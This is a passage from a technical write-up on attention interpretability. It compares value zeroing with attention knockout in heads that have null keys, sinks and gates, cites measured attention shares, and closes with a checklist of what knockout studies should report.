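The earlier formulas still work if *m* includes this null key. Suppose the three-key head gains a null key, so that the exponentials are 5, 3, 2 and 10, with the null key last. The weights are then 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.50, and the head contributes 1.05 to the token score. Zeroing the value of key 1 lowers this by 0.25. Knockout frees 0.25 of weight, but two-thirds of it goes to the null key, so redistribution adds only about 0.27. The knockout's total effect is about +0.02, compared with +1.1 in the original head.

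Wang measured how much attention a null key receives in models with 10 million to 350 million parameters. It received 12% of the attention in the smallest models and 54% in the largest. It also displaced the ordinary sink. At 124 million parameters, the first token's share of the remaining attention fell from 6.0% to 0.5%, and its value vector returned to roughly normal length. In gpt-oss-20b, the null key received 34 to 48% of the attention.

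When a knockout blocks a query's attention to a token, the null key absorbs some of the freed weight. Redirecting all of that weight to the null key gives exactly the same output as value zeroing for that query. A researcher who saves only the weights on real tokens will find that the rows don't sum to one and could mistake the missing weight for a bug.

An extra *learned* token at the start of the text is different because it has its own value. As Wang points out, any attention it receives still adds that value to the output.

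### Gates

A gate multiplies part of the attention calculation by a learned factor. If it multiplies the head's output by *g*, value zeroing gives *g*·(1 − *p*)·*m* and knockout gives *g*·*m*. The weights still sum to one and the softmax still redistributes the freed weight, so the gate only scales the difference between the two results, to *g*·*p*·*m*. When the model computes *g* from the query's own vector, intervening in that layer doesn't change *g*, so a nearly closed gate stays nearly closed and makes both effects hard to detect.

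Output gates do reduce sinks. Zuhri and colleagues compared several designs in short training runs of 340-million-parameter models:

| Attention type | Heads with a first-token sink |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89% |
| Softmax with a fixed null option | 16.36% |
| Softmax with a learned null option, as in gpt-oss | 8.78% |
| Softmax with an output gate | 2.00% |
| Softpick | 0% |

Knockouts can be harmful even when the figure is low. If a model has a null option, much of the freed weight can still go there, even though no real token is a sink. A model with an output gate has no null option or sink to absorb the freed weight, so more of it goes to ordinary tokens. Redistribution could then matter more when the target is an ordinary token, although nobody seems to have measured this.

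Wang tested a gate on each value that depends only on the value itself. With this gate, the first token still drew 7.1% of the attention, slightly more than the 6.0% without a gate. Its value vector had an ordinary length, but the gate suppressed it before it reached the output. In a model like this, *v* in the formulas has to be the value after the gate. Someone who measured *v* before the gate would expect value zeroing of the first token to remove a full-sized contribution, even though the gate already blocks most of it.

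### What to record

A published knockout is much easier to interpret if the report includes:

- The target's weight *p* in the untouched run, for every edited head and query. With many heads, the median and the largest values are more informative than a mean, because a few heads with *p* close to 1 can produce most of the redistribution.
- Where the freed weight went. This means comparing saved rows from both runs and listing the gains for sinks, any null option and the main groups of tokens.
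- The replacement value: zero, a mean (and the texts behind it) or a donor (and how it differs from the original).
- The layers, heads and query positions, and whether a value edit applied to one query or to all of them.
- The type of attention, including any gate or null option, and the formula or code for the cut.
- The effects of value zeroing and knockout on the same signed outcome, with intervals, plus the redistribution run and the interaction if the researcher ran it.
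- The verdict from each cut on whether the connection matters, judged against a threshold chosen in advance. Both verdicts belong in the report even when they disagree.
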